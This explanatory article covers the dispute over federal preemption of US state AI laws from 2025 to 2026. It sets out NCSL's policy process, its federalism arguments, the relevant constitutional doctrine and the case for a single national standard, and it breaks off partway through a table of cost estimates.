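# The National Conference of State Legislatures on AI law: state experiment or a national standard

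## What NCSL is and how the dispute over state AI laws arose

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan association that represents the legislatures of the 50 US states, Washington, D.C., and the US territories. State legislators and legislative staff founded it in 1975. It provides research and training for its members, and its Washington office lobbies Congress and federal agencies on their behalf. Since 2025 it has opposed a series of federal attempts to override state laws on artificial intelligence, including those passed by Colorado, Tennessee and California. NCSL wants states to be free to experiment while Congress sets minimum protections. The White House, much of the technology industry and several think tanks want one national standard instead. Congress has so far passed neither minimum protections nor a national standard.

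### How NCSL reaches a position

NCSL opposed federal override of state law long before the dispute about AI. Its mission statement, as given in National Nonprofits' *National Conference of State Legislatures*, commits it to seek protection from "unwarranted federal preemption". Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. NCSL's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) calls the legislatures "the laboratories of democracy", meaning that states can try policies separately, learn from each other's results and avoid each other's failures. The agenda for its 2026 summit in Chicago, in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026), included items on preserving state authority over cryptocurrency kiosks and over services that advance workers their wages before payday. NCSL would therefore probably resist a federal override of state AI laws whatever those laws contained, so its opposition is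 weak evidence that any particular law is good.

NCSL states its formal positions on federal matters in policy directives and resolutions. Ramsdell (2022) explained to members in *Don't Miss the Annual Business Meeting in Denver* that these define its advocacy. NCSL's *Summary of NCSL Policy Process* (2025) describes how a proposal becomes a directive. A new proposal must reach the Washington office 30 days before the annual business meeting, which falls on the last day of the summer Legislative Summit. NCSL posts the text online at least 20 days before the meeting. A standing committee considers the proposal first (NCSL has one for technology and communications) and can act only if appointed legislators from at least ten states are present.

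Each state has one vote, which follows the majority of its legislators in the room. If they split evenly, the state counts as "present". A directive needs the votes of three-fourths of the states that answered the latest quorum call. States that abstain or vote "present" stay in that total, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If 40 states answered the call, 29 vote in favor and 11 abstain, the directive fails by one vote.

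A proposal that clears committee unanimously goes onto a consent calendar for the business meeting. A single no vote in committee sends it to the debate calendar, and any three member jurisdictions can move an item there from the consent calendar. The business meeting needs legislators from at least 20 states. The three-fourths rule makes it hard for one party to pass a directive alone, though at a thinly attended meeting 15 states could in principle adopt one on behalf of all the states. Under NCSL's *Rules of Procedure*, a committee may also adopt a directive between summits, but must label it as the committee's own position. Directives do not expire, but the responsible committee must review each one at least every four years. Resolutions lapse after a year unless members reaffirm them.

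None of this binds a state. A directive sets the position that NCSL's lobbyists take with Congress and federal agencies, and it is not a model law for legislatures to copy. A state whose delegates voted for NCSL's AI directive may regulate AI heavily or not at all, and its legislators may even campaign for preemption.

### What preemption does to a state law

Federal law can displace state law in several ways, and much of the argument depends on which one Congress picks. Suppose a state requires employers that screen job applicants with AI to notify each applicant beforehand and list the traits the software scores.

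Congress then passes a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. It requires every employer that uses AI to tell applicants so. The state law remains fully in force because it requires more than the minimum. An employer in that state complies with both laws by sending the longer notice. Applicants in a neighboring state with no law of its own now get the short notice.

If Congress makes the same rule a federal ceiling, which states may not exceed, the state can no longer require the list of traits, and applicants everywhere get only the short notice.

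A moratorium is a ban on enacting or enforcing state AI laws for a set period. Suppose it lasts ten years and Congress sets no federal rule. The state's law stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it during that time, and employers need not send any notice. In the eleventh year the law becomes enforceable again, unless Congress has extended the ban. Congress can also pair a moratorium with federal rules, which makes it work much like a temporary ceiling.

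Most preemption bills include a savings clause, a provision that says which state laws survive. In the hiring example, a clause might save "laws of general applicability", meaning laws that do not single out AI. An applicant whom the software rejected because of her race could still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination law, even during a moratorium. The clause would not save the notice requirement, which applies only to AI. A moratorium with broad savings clauses may therefore displace less state law than a ceiling with narrow ones.

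Courts can find that federal law preempts state law even when Congress has not said so explicitly, for instance when nobody could obey both laws at once. But there must be a valid federal law for the state law to conflict with, and that requirement has hindered every attempt to preempt state AI laws without Congress.

Courts can also strike down state laws without any act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from it that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. If the hiring law covered only software from out-of-state vendors, a court would almost certainly strike it down. If it treated all vendors alike but forced national employers to rebuild their hiring systems, a court would weigh that burden against the benefit to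 local applicants, and the outcome would be much harder to predict.

### The federal attempts, 2025 to 2026

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rules in exchange. Senate Republicans were using a procedure that allows only budgetary provisions, so they rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition because a compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote, and senators who favored preemption, including the provision's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted with the majority.

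*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republican lawmakers were "again shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws. This time they wanted to add it to the defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, so it attracts provisions that could not pass alone. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in".

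President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on indirect pressure. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to the money in a federal broadband program left over for purposes other than building networks. The Justice Department has since challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled.

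On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for the statute it wanted. The document consists of nonbinding recommendations, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, point out, so it displaced nothing by itself. EWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes its central request: Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and create one minimally burdensome standard, "not fifty discordant ones". The framework also has a list of powers that states would keep. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* gives the main items:

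- enforcing general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud
- zoning for AI infrastructure such as data centers
- deciding how the state itself uses AI, for example in policing and public schools

States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

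The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also distinguishes between developing AI and using it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on the use or deployment of models would be exempt. The hiring-notice law would therefore survive, since it regulates employers who use AI. The draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to a document from Trahan's office.

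The same document also covered California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. It described these laws as "federalized" and said state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between "federalizing" a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt all three.

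Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to undergo an outside audit twice a year and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The preemption and the authority of the federal center in charge of these rules would both expire after three years, so Congress would have to revisit both.

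On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Also in July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether either this theory or the Justice Department's task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

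On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. One aim, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), was to avoid a patchwork, the critics' word for differing state laws that bind the same company at once. The bill would preempt less state law than the executive branch had proposed. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Savings clauses would protect general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing.

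### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act did not get far in that form. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that many Democrats regarded the preemption provisions as a nonstarter and that some feared Republicans would force a bill through between the election and the new year.

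Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and take control in January 2027 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). On November 19, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that reverses the earlier approach. Under what she calls "floor preemption," state laws more protective than the bill would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted. It is not obvious who would decide which laws are more protective. For example, if a state required a shorter hiring notice than Congress did but required it a week earlier, either side could claim to have the stronger rule.

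Two rival proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count these and the revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier AI bills now before Congress, and note that none would preempt stronger state laws. A year earlier, the debate was about how many state laws to suspend.

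None of the three is close to passage. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act. Bills expire when the outgoing Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even 56 senators would be four short of the 60 needed to end debate. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) observes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Democrats would be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override it.

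Hashim nonetheless expected a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in the first months of 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) are more guarded in the most recent assessment, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written on December 7. They think the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but they do not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

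## NCSL's case for state authority

NCSL's position on AI applies a policy that it holds on every subject. That policy, the Federalism directive, covers preemption, grant conditions, criminal law and federal regulation. It sets out NCSL's general arguments for leaving decisions to the states and the conditions under which NCSL would accept a federal override. The most recent version went to the floor of the August 2025 summit.

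### Liberty, speed and room to fail

NCSL bases its liberty argument on *New York v. United States* (1992), in which the Supreme Court said that the Constitution divides authority between federal and state governments "for the protection of individuals". If one government fails to protect someone, that person can turn to the other. For example, a rejected job applicant may still have a remedy under state law if Congress ignores biased hiring software.

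NCSL used to quote more of that passage. *NCSL's Policy Directives and Resolutions (2023)*, a mark-up that shows both deleted and inserted words, includes the preceding sentence, in which the Court denied that the Constitution protects state sovereignty for the benefit of states or their officials. On that reasoning, a legislature's loss of power harms liberty only if it leaves individuals less protected. A demanding federal law could protect the applicant better than a state with no AI law. The liberty argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state law than against a strict national standard.

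NCSL also argues that states are "inherently capable of moving more quickly" than Congress to correct errors. The directive gives no evidence for this. States have passed AI laws faster than Congress, but that doesn't show they can fix bad ones faster. Many legislatures sit for only a few months a year, and the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every second year. *Lawmakers tout states' agility in responding to AI's effects on labor market* (Pluribus News, 2026) reports that a Connecticut Democrat and a Utah Republican both praised states' ability to respond quickly at the 2026 summit. They were talking about education and retraining programs, which states could run under any of the main preemption proposals.

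A better version of the argument is that a bad federal ceiling, unlike a bad state law, binds every state until Congress agrees on a replacement. NCSL makes roughly this point when it credits federalism with innovation at "less risk to the nation".

The 2023 mark-up also includes a sentence asking federal officials to accept that "failure is a risk associated with experimentation" and not to judge new programs too early. That sentence is missing from the clean text in NCSL's *2023 Consent Calendar* (2023) and from the 2025 version. The laboratory argument still depends on that idea, because states can learn from each other's failures only if some are allowed to fail. States also need to know which laws failed, but NCSL's preemption test does not require a state to measure what its law achieved or to repeal one that did not work.

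### Brandeis's laboratory

The image of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and could refuse one where existing businesses met demand. The Supreme Court struck down the rule, but Brandeis would have let Oklahoma try it. In the passage NCSL quotes, he called it a happy feature of the federal system that one state can, if its citizens wish, "serve as a laboratory" and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

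Brandeis was asking his fellow judges for restraint. The Court had struck down Oklahoma's law under the Fourteenth Amendment, and no act of Congress was involved, so his dissent does not show that Congress must leave state experiments alone. NCSL is asking Congress to adopt the same restraint voluntarily.

He ends by describing the experiment as carrying no risk for other states, so spillover (the effect of one state's law on people or companies outside it) is a problem for the analogy. Oklahoma's rule determined who could sell ice in Oklahoma. A law that makes employers notify local job applicants about AI is similar, since an employer can send the notice in one state and not in the next. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if a state regulates the training, customers everywhere may get a safer model, or a later and more expensive one.

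A state's inaction can also harm other states, for example if it allows a company to release a model that helps people build weapons. Brandeis's condition therefore does not always favor less state regulation, though it does weaken the case for leaving the most dangerous systems to each state separately. NCSL quotes the condition without explaining how to tell which AI laws meet it.

### When NCSL would accept preemption

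The directive does not rule out preemption but opposes it "without substantial justification, compelling need, and broad consensus". The 2025 version defines these terms, which the 2023 version left undefined. A substantial justification is a reason so significant that preemption is necessary to reach a particular national objective or resolve a direct conflict between state and federal law. A compelling need exists when states cannot manage a problem effectively, for example in national security, public health emergencies or large-scale disasters. Broad consensus means widespread bipartisan support among the states and in the federal government.

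The directive then adds a stricter test. Preemption must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and its supporters must clearly show that:

1. the exercise of authority by individual states has caused widespread and serious conflicts that severely burden the national economy or other national goals
2. solving the problem is necessary, and not merely desirable, to achieve a compelling national interest (the 2023 version had "objective")
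3. preemption is the only reasonable means of solving it

*The Law of Preemption* (2020), a treatise from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), distinguishes the policy dispute over when federal rules should replace state ones from the legal dispute over whether an existing federal law does so. NCSL's conditions are a political test that belongs to the policy dispute, so a court would not strike down a statute for failing them.

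The first condition requires conflicts that have already happened, so a company cannot meet it by predicting that fifty AI laws will become unmanageable. This protects states from preemption based on speculation, but it also requires the damage to become severe before Congress may act. Supporters of preemption carry the whole burden of proof, and states do not have to show that their laws work.

How hard the third condition is to meet depends on whether state laws merely differ or truly conflict. An employer facing a short notice requirement in one state and a long one in another can send the long notice everywhere, so preemption is not the only reasonable solution. But if one state requires a disclosure that another forbids, a federal floor can't help, because both requirements would remain until Congress displaced at least one of them.

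The National Governors Association has a looser test than NCSL for when Congress may preempt state law. Under its *Principles of Federalism*, Congress should preempt only as far as necessary to achieve "a clearly stated national objective", and state laws need not have done serious harm first. But the governors also want federal legislation to let states keep enforcing stricter standards, so they would give up less state law than NCSL would if Congress acted.

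NCSL also wants Congress to notify governors and legislative leaders when it intends to preempt state law, and to let them comment before enactment. It wants members of Congress to find out which of their own state's laws a bill would displace before they vote on it. Such a check would have been useful in June 2026, when even the meaning of "federalizing" the state laws on frontier models was in dispute.

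### The AI directive and its 2026 revision

NCSL opposed AI preemption more strongly in 2025 than in 2024. The AI resolution in its *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024) warned that preemption "could interfere" with states' efforts and asked Congress to consult the states. A year later, according to MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings*, NCSL moved to turn the resolution into a directive. The new text went to the floor in August 2025, five weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium. It says NCSL "strongly opposes any attempt" by Congress, federal agencies or the administration to preempt state AI laws or undermine state authority over AI policy.

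NCSL argues that preemption would stop states from responding quickly as the technology changes and would damage public trust in AI governance. The trust argument is hard to assess without evidence that people care which government protects them. NCSL does want federal legislation to set a floor, a "strong baseline" that protects data privacy, makes AI-driven decisions transparent and keeps meaningful human oversight of critical systems.

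For the July 2026 summit, the technology committee's co-chairs, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah, introduced a longer version, printed in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026). It keeps the sentence about "any attempt" word for word. The main additions are requests for:

- clear savings clauses, transition periods and coordination, so that states can continue to enforce their laws
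- "narrow baseline expectations" for clearly defined high-risk uses, with states free to adapt protections to sectors such as employment, housing and health care
- reporting duties for models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety, or systemic risks
- mandatory evaluation of the most advanced generative AI systems before deployment, including for their ability to facilitate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm

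In the revision, NCSL also warns against unnecessary regulatory burdens, which makes it friendlier to industry in places than the 2025 directive. NCSL wants a voluntary incident reporting system, whereas the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft would have made reporting mandatory for frontier developers. NCSL asks for much more on advanced models than it did in 2025, but a required evaluation is still weaker than the federal approval that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require, since a developer could in principle fail the evaluation and release the model anyway.

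The committee sent an amended text to the July 29 business meeting on the consent calendar, which means its vote was unanimous. Among other changes, the committee added electoral deepfakes to the malicious uses that states and Congress should address. NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026) has no AI item. Neither calendar records the final vote, so adoption is likely but unconfirmed. If the states did not adopt the revision, the 2025 directive remains in force. NCSL lists the text as a "consent resolution", although the co-chairs had introduced it as an amended directive. If the label is correct, the one-year limit on resolutions applies to the revision.

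### Does "any attempt" fit the conditions?

Taken literally, the AI directive's opposition to "any" attempt at preemption contradicts NCSL's policy of permitting preemption under three conditions. The directive could be read as NCSL's judgment that no AI proposal so far has met those conditions. That judgment would be defensible for the 2025 moratorium, but the directive contains no such finding, and "any" also covers proposals not yet drafted.

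NCSL has made exceptions for other national markets. In the banking directive on the same 2025 calendar, NCSL acknowledges that a uniform credit reporting system benefits the national economy and "does not oppose the preemption of state law in limited areas". On data breaches, it prefers a federal floor, but if Congress chose to preempt anyway, NCSL would want it to displace only state laws that are inconsistent with the federal standard and to require strong notification of consumers. Lenders across the country use the same credit files, much as businesses use the same AI models. NCSL's general principles would therefore allow it to accept limited preemption of state rules for AI developers.

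Until recently, NCSL made a similar concession about the internet. In the 2024 internet directive, it recognized that there "may be a need for uniformity" because data crosses state lines. The sentence still appears in the committee mark-up in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), but not in the version that went to the floor that August, which supports strong federal baseline standards that states can exceed. NCSL gives no reason for the change, and data still crosses state lines. Since the AI directive took its harder line at the same meeting, NCSL most likely did not want to give supporters of preemption a useful quotation, though it may have concluded that a federal baseline would provide enough uniformity.

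The 2026 revision brings NCSL closer to accepting some preemption in practice. Savings clauses matter most in laws that displace state law, although they can also stop courts from inferring preemption that Congress did not intend. Transition periods make most sense if someone has to adjust to new federal rules. The request for federal evaluation of dangerous models also fits the Federalism directive's definition of compelling need, which includes national security. Such evaluation is probably the part of AI policy most likely to meet NCSL's conditions for preemption.

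The governors have gone further than NCSL in dividing responsibility between Congress and the states. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the National Governors Association wants a federal framework for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children. NCSL's 2026 requests suggest a similar division, but it has not said that states should give up anything in exchange. The phrase "any attempt" may therefore work best as an opening position in a negotiation. Congress can infer from it that NCSL will resist, but not which compromise NCSL would accept.

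### The arguments against the 2025 proposals

In November 2025, NCSL objected to both a Republican attempt to put preemption into the defense bill and an executive order that the White House was considering. MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025) quotes NCSL's president, Marcus C. Evans Jr., and president-elect, Barry Usher, who argued that such efforts "undermine the democratic process" and disregard bipartisan work in the states. They called for "partnership, not preemption".

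The democratic argument is weaker against a federal statute passed after hearings and open debate. Voters elect Congress too, so such a statute is no less democratic than a state law. The argument is stronger against a preemption provision attached to an unrelated defense bill, which gets less scrutiny, or an executive order, which Congress doesn't vote on.

After President Trump signed the order in December, NCSL responded jointly with the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and three other groups, which represent state governments, cities and mayors. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* argues mostly on practical grounds that states had spent years on hearings, working groups and bipartisan laws to protect children, prevent fraud and safeguard privacy. The groups argued that the order ignored this work, created uncertainty about federal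 funding and risked weaker protections and expensive lawsuits.

The groups did not dispute that the country needs to compete globally, but argued that cooperation was the best way to do it. They asked the president for an Intergovernmental AI Working Group to identify state innovations that could inform national policy. They also called for a "strong, unified framework". That phrase leaves the main disagreement open, because such a framework could set national minimum standards and let states exceed them, or bar states from going further. A working group could help draft either kind, but it could not settle whether the federal or state government prevails when the two disagree.

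### What the Constitution allows

NCSL's constitutional argument is stronger against the president and federal agencies than against Congress. The Tenth Amendment, which NCSL calls the cornerstone of federalism, reserves to the states and the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. But the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which clearly includes the sale of AI models and services across state lines. When Congress uses that power validly, its law overrides conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause.

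NCSL cites *United States v. Lopez* (1995) to show that the commerce power has limits. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in that case because carrying a gun there was not economic activity, but AI development by large companies plainly is economic activity. NCSL also says Congress should use the power only for a "compelling need." That standard is NCSL's own, and courts do not apply it to ordinary economic legislation.

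The Tenth Amendment does more to protect states from commandeering, or being forced to make or carry out federal policy. In *New York v. United States*, the Court held that Congress could not force states to choose between taking ownership of radioactive waste and regulating it as Congress directed. Congress may impose duties on AI companies and override conflicting state rules, but it may not order a state legislature to pass an AI law or state officials to enforce a federal one. NCSL's Federalism directive acknowledges the power to preempt and asks only that Congress not use it to commandeer states.

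A moratorium with no federal rules is harder to defend as preemption. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. The Court explained that a preemptive law must regulate private actors, and that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what they may enact. The House's 2025 moratorium imposed no new duties on AI companies, so states could have argued that it broke this rule. NCSL's directive supports that argument because it describes preemption as the federal government "assuming responsibility for regulating".

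The same decision would have given the moratorium's defenders a good reply. Federal law also forbids states to regulate airline fares and routes, and the Court read that ban as giving airlines a right to operate free of such state rules. Congress could try to give AI developers a similar right. A bare moratorium is therefore open to challenge, but not clearly unconstitutional.

NCSL insists that federal agencies need "express statutory authority from Congress to preempt" state law. NCSL's 2023 mark-up still contained a looser alternative, "clear evidence" that Congress intended preemption. The current wording is stricter than the law. Under *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), a valid agency regulation can displace state law even if Congress never mentioned preemption, as long as the agency acts within the powers Congress gave it. NCSL also wants Congress to codify Executive Order 13132,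 President Clinton's 1999 order on federalism, although that order lets agencies rely on the "clear evidence" that NCSL's wording now excludes.

Even under the looser rule, an agency needs some power from Congress. This is a serious problem for the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement, because a policy statement does not have the legal force of a regulation. It is also a problem for the threat to withhold broadband money. In its Federalism directive, NCSL maintains that grant conditions should be unambiguous and reasonably related to the purpose of the spending, and that existing grants should not automatically acquire new ones. Courts hold Congress to similar standards of clarity and relatedness, and the president generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize.

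NCSL's remaining constitutional argument is that courts should apply the dormant Commerce Clause cautiously. It cites *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever they were raised. The Supreme Court upheld the ban even though most of the compliance costs fell on producers in other states. A state law can evidently survive with far greater effects on other states than Brandeis had in mind.

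The decision would help a state defend an AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike, but it does not guarantee success, because the justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. It also does not protect state laws from Congress. The Court acknowledged that Congress could regulate the interstate pork trade and preempt conflicting state laws, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

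## The case for a single national standard

### When one state's law reaches the whole country

Critics of state AI laws complain that many of these laws have effects beyond the state that passed them. They rarely object to experiments that stay inside one state. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that the ideal of states as laboratories "does not work" when one or two large states in effect set the rule for everyone (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

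Suppose California required developers to test every model for bias before releasing it. A developer could train a separate model for California, leave the country's most populous state, or test the one model it sells everywhere. Testing would usually be cheapest. Customers in Texas would then help pay for a rule made by legislators they can't vote for. Texas would also lose its own experiment, because it couldn't see what happens without the tests if nobody offered an untested model. Thierer takes this last point from the legal scholar Dan Burk, who made it about internet regulation in 1997. It is a better objection than the usual one about cost because it holds even if NCSL is right about why state experiments are valuable.

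The argument doesn't apply to rules that companies can confine to one state, such as the hiring notice, and Thierer accepts much of this. He would preempt state rules on frontier models and state bias audit requirements, but would let states enforce general laws against harmful uses and govern AI in policing, schools and elections.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment, that no state was close to setting national AI policy in September 2025. They argue that Congress has reason to override a single outlier state when its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food met both conditions. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law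 took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that barred state labeling rules.

Later evidence somewhat strengthens Thierer's case. In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators then passed a similar bill that adds yearly outside audits. An audit done to satisfy Illinois would cover the same model that everyone uses, so Texans would share its benefit as well as its cost.

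Thierer also argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. This is probably the best reason for federal control of frontier models, and NCSL partly concedes it by asking for federal evaluation of the most advanced systems.

NCSL replies that states and Congress must earn uniformity through collaboration. States have already converged somewhat without Congress. Brennen counts six Democratic-controlled and eight Republican-controlled states that enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, most of them building on earlier laws in California and New York. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, which covers state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, also finds a growing consensus on how to govern AI. But collaboration has also failed to produce uniformity. Colorado's AI Act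 came out of a multistate working group, and several states considered similar bills, yet Fu and Phillips-Robins found that only Colorado had passed one.

Individual states also have little reason to hold back from regulating AI. Thierer quotes Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, who worried in 2025 about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". The following year Lamont signed a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A governor can dislike the patchwork and still think that local voters need protection now. If every governor reasons this way, collaboration will probably produce similar laws at best, and companies will still have to check each one.

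### Interstate commerce

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI is by its nature "almost always a matter of interstate, not intrastate, commerce." Models and computing power serve customers across state lines, so a company might withhold a product from the entire country to avoid breaking one state's law. Cato would limit states mostly to governing their own use of AI and clarifying that existing laws apply when someone uses AI to break them.

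The premise that AI is interstate commerce is largely true, but it shows only that Congress may regulate AI, which NCSL doesn't dispute, and not that states should stay out. Charlie Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, points to technologies that are just as interstate. It recounts how the federal ban on state regulation of airline fares and routes left in place state laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. Electricity crosses state lines too, and states still license electricians. A landlord in Denver who screens tenants with software from another state is engaged in interstate commerce, but the effect on the tenant is local.

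Uniform rules can also be strict. Cato warns that preemption could give federal agencies unchecked authority over AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins make a similar point about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, whose critics accuse them of slowing innovation more than safety requires. If a single federal regulator is slow, companies can't turn to a more permissive state.

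### Competition with China, and preemption without replacement

The White House adds that the country can't have discordant rules while it competes with others for leadership in AI. Thierer makes the same argument about China and compares a patchwork of state laws to "shooting ourselves in the foot" early in a race. This argument justifies preemption only if state laws slow the leading developers enough to affect that competition, and Thierer doesn't estimate how much time they have lost. Most state AI laws concern particular uses, such as deepfakes or insurance decisions, which have little to do with who builds the best model.

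National security can also be a reason for stricter rules. Brennen notes that the Trump administration has itself restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on security grounds. The competition argument is therefore a much stronger case for federal control of frontier models than for having few rules.

Some supporters think the need is urgent enough to ask for preemption first and federal rules later. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily while it develops a lasting framework. Bullock had already objected that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state rules with nothing. He argues that once states can't regulate, Congress has less political incentive to agree on federal rules. It also has less to learn from, because no new state laws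 take effect.

More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties raised the same objection in a June 16, 2026, letter opposing the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the letter. It came from a separate coalition, not NCSL, although one signer, Paul Cutler of Utah, co-chairs NCSL's technology committee. The coalition had opposed preemption before, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

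The draft would have preempted state laws on the development of every AI model, but it imposed federal duties on only the largest frontier developers. The lawmakers therefore overstated the problem when they wrote that it would override these laws without a federal framework to replace them. Still, if a state regulated how a small vendor trained its hiring software, that rule would have lapsed with no equivalent federal duty.

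### What the cost estimates measure

Industry groups argue mainly from compliance costs. CCIA, which CFO Dive describes as lobbying for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, surveyed the year's state legislation in December 2026. According to Jones's summary, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026), companies face definitions, obligations and enforcement standards that differ from state to state. This plausibly hurts small firms most, because reading a new statute costs a startup nearly as much as it costs Google, and the startup has far fewer sales to spread the expense over. Exemptions can reduce the problem, and Colorado's original act had some for small businesses.

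The burden is much harder to quantify. The most prominent estimates appear in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a Colorado study by the Common Sense Institute (2025), an article by Crenshaw and Richards (2025) for the US Chamber of Commerce, and *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. CCIA and the Chamber, which produced their own figures, represent businesses that would benefit from preemption. ITIF recommends preemption in the same report as its estimate.

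| Source | Headline cost | Laws covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | $600 billion to the federal government, 2026–2035 | All state laws that target AI | Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy |
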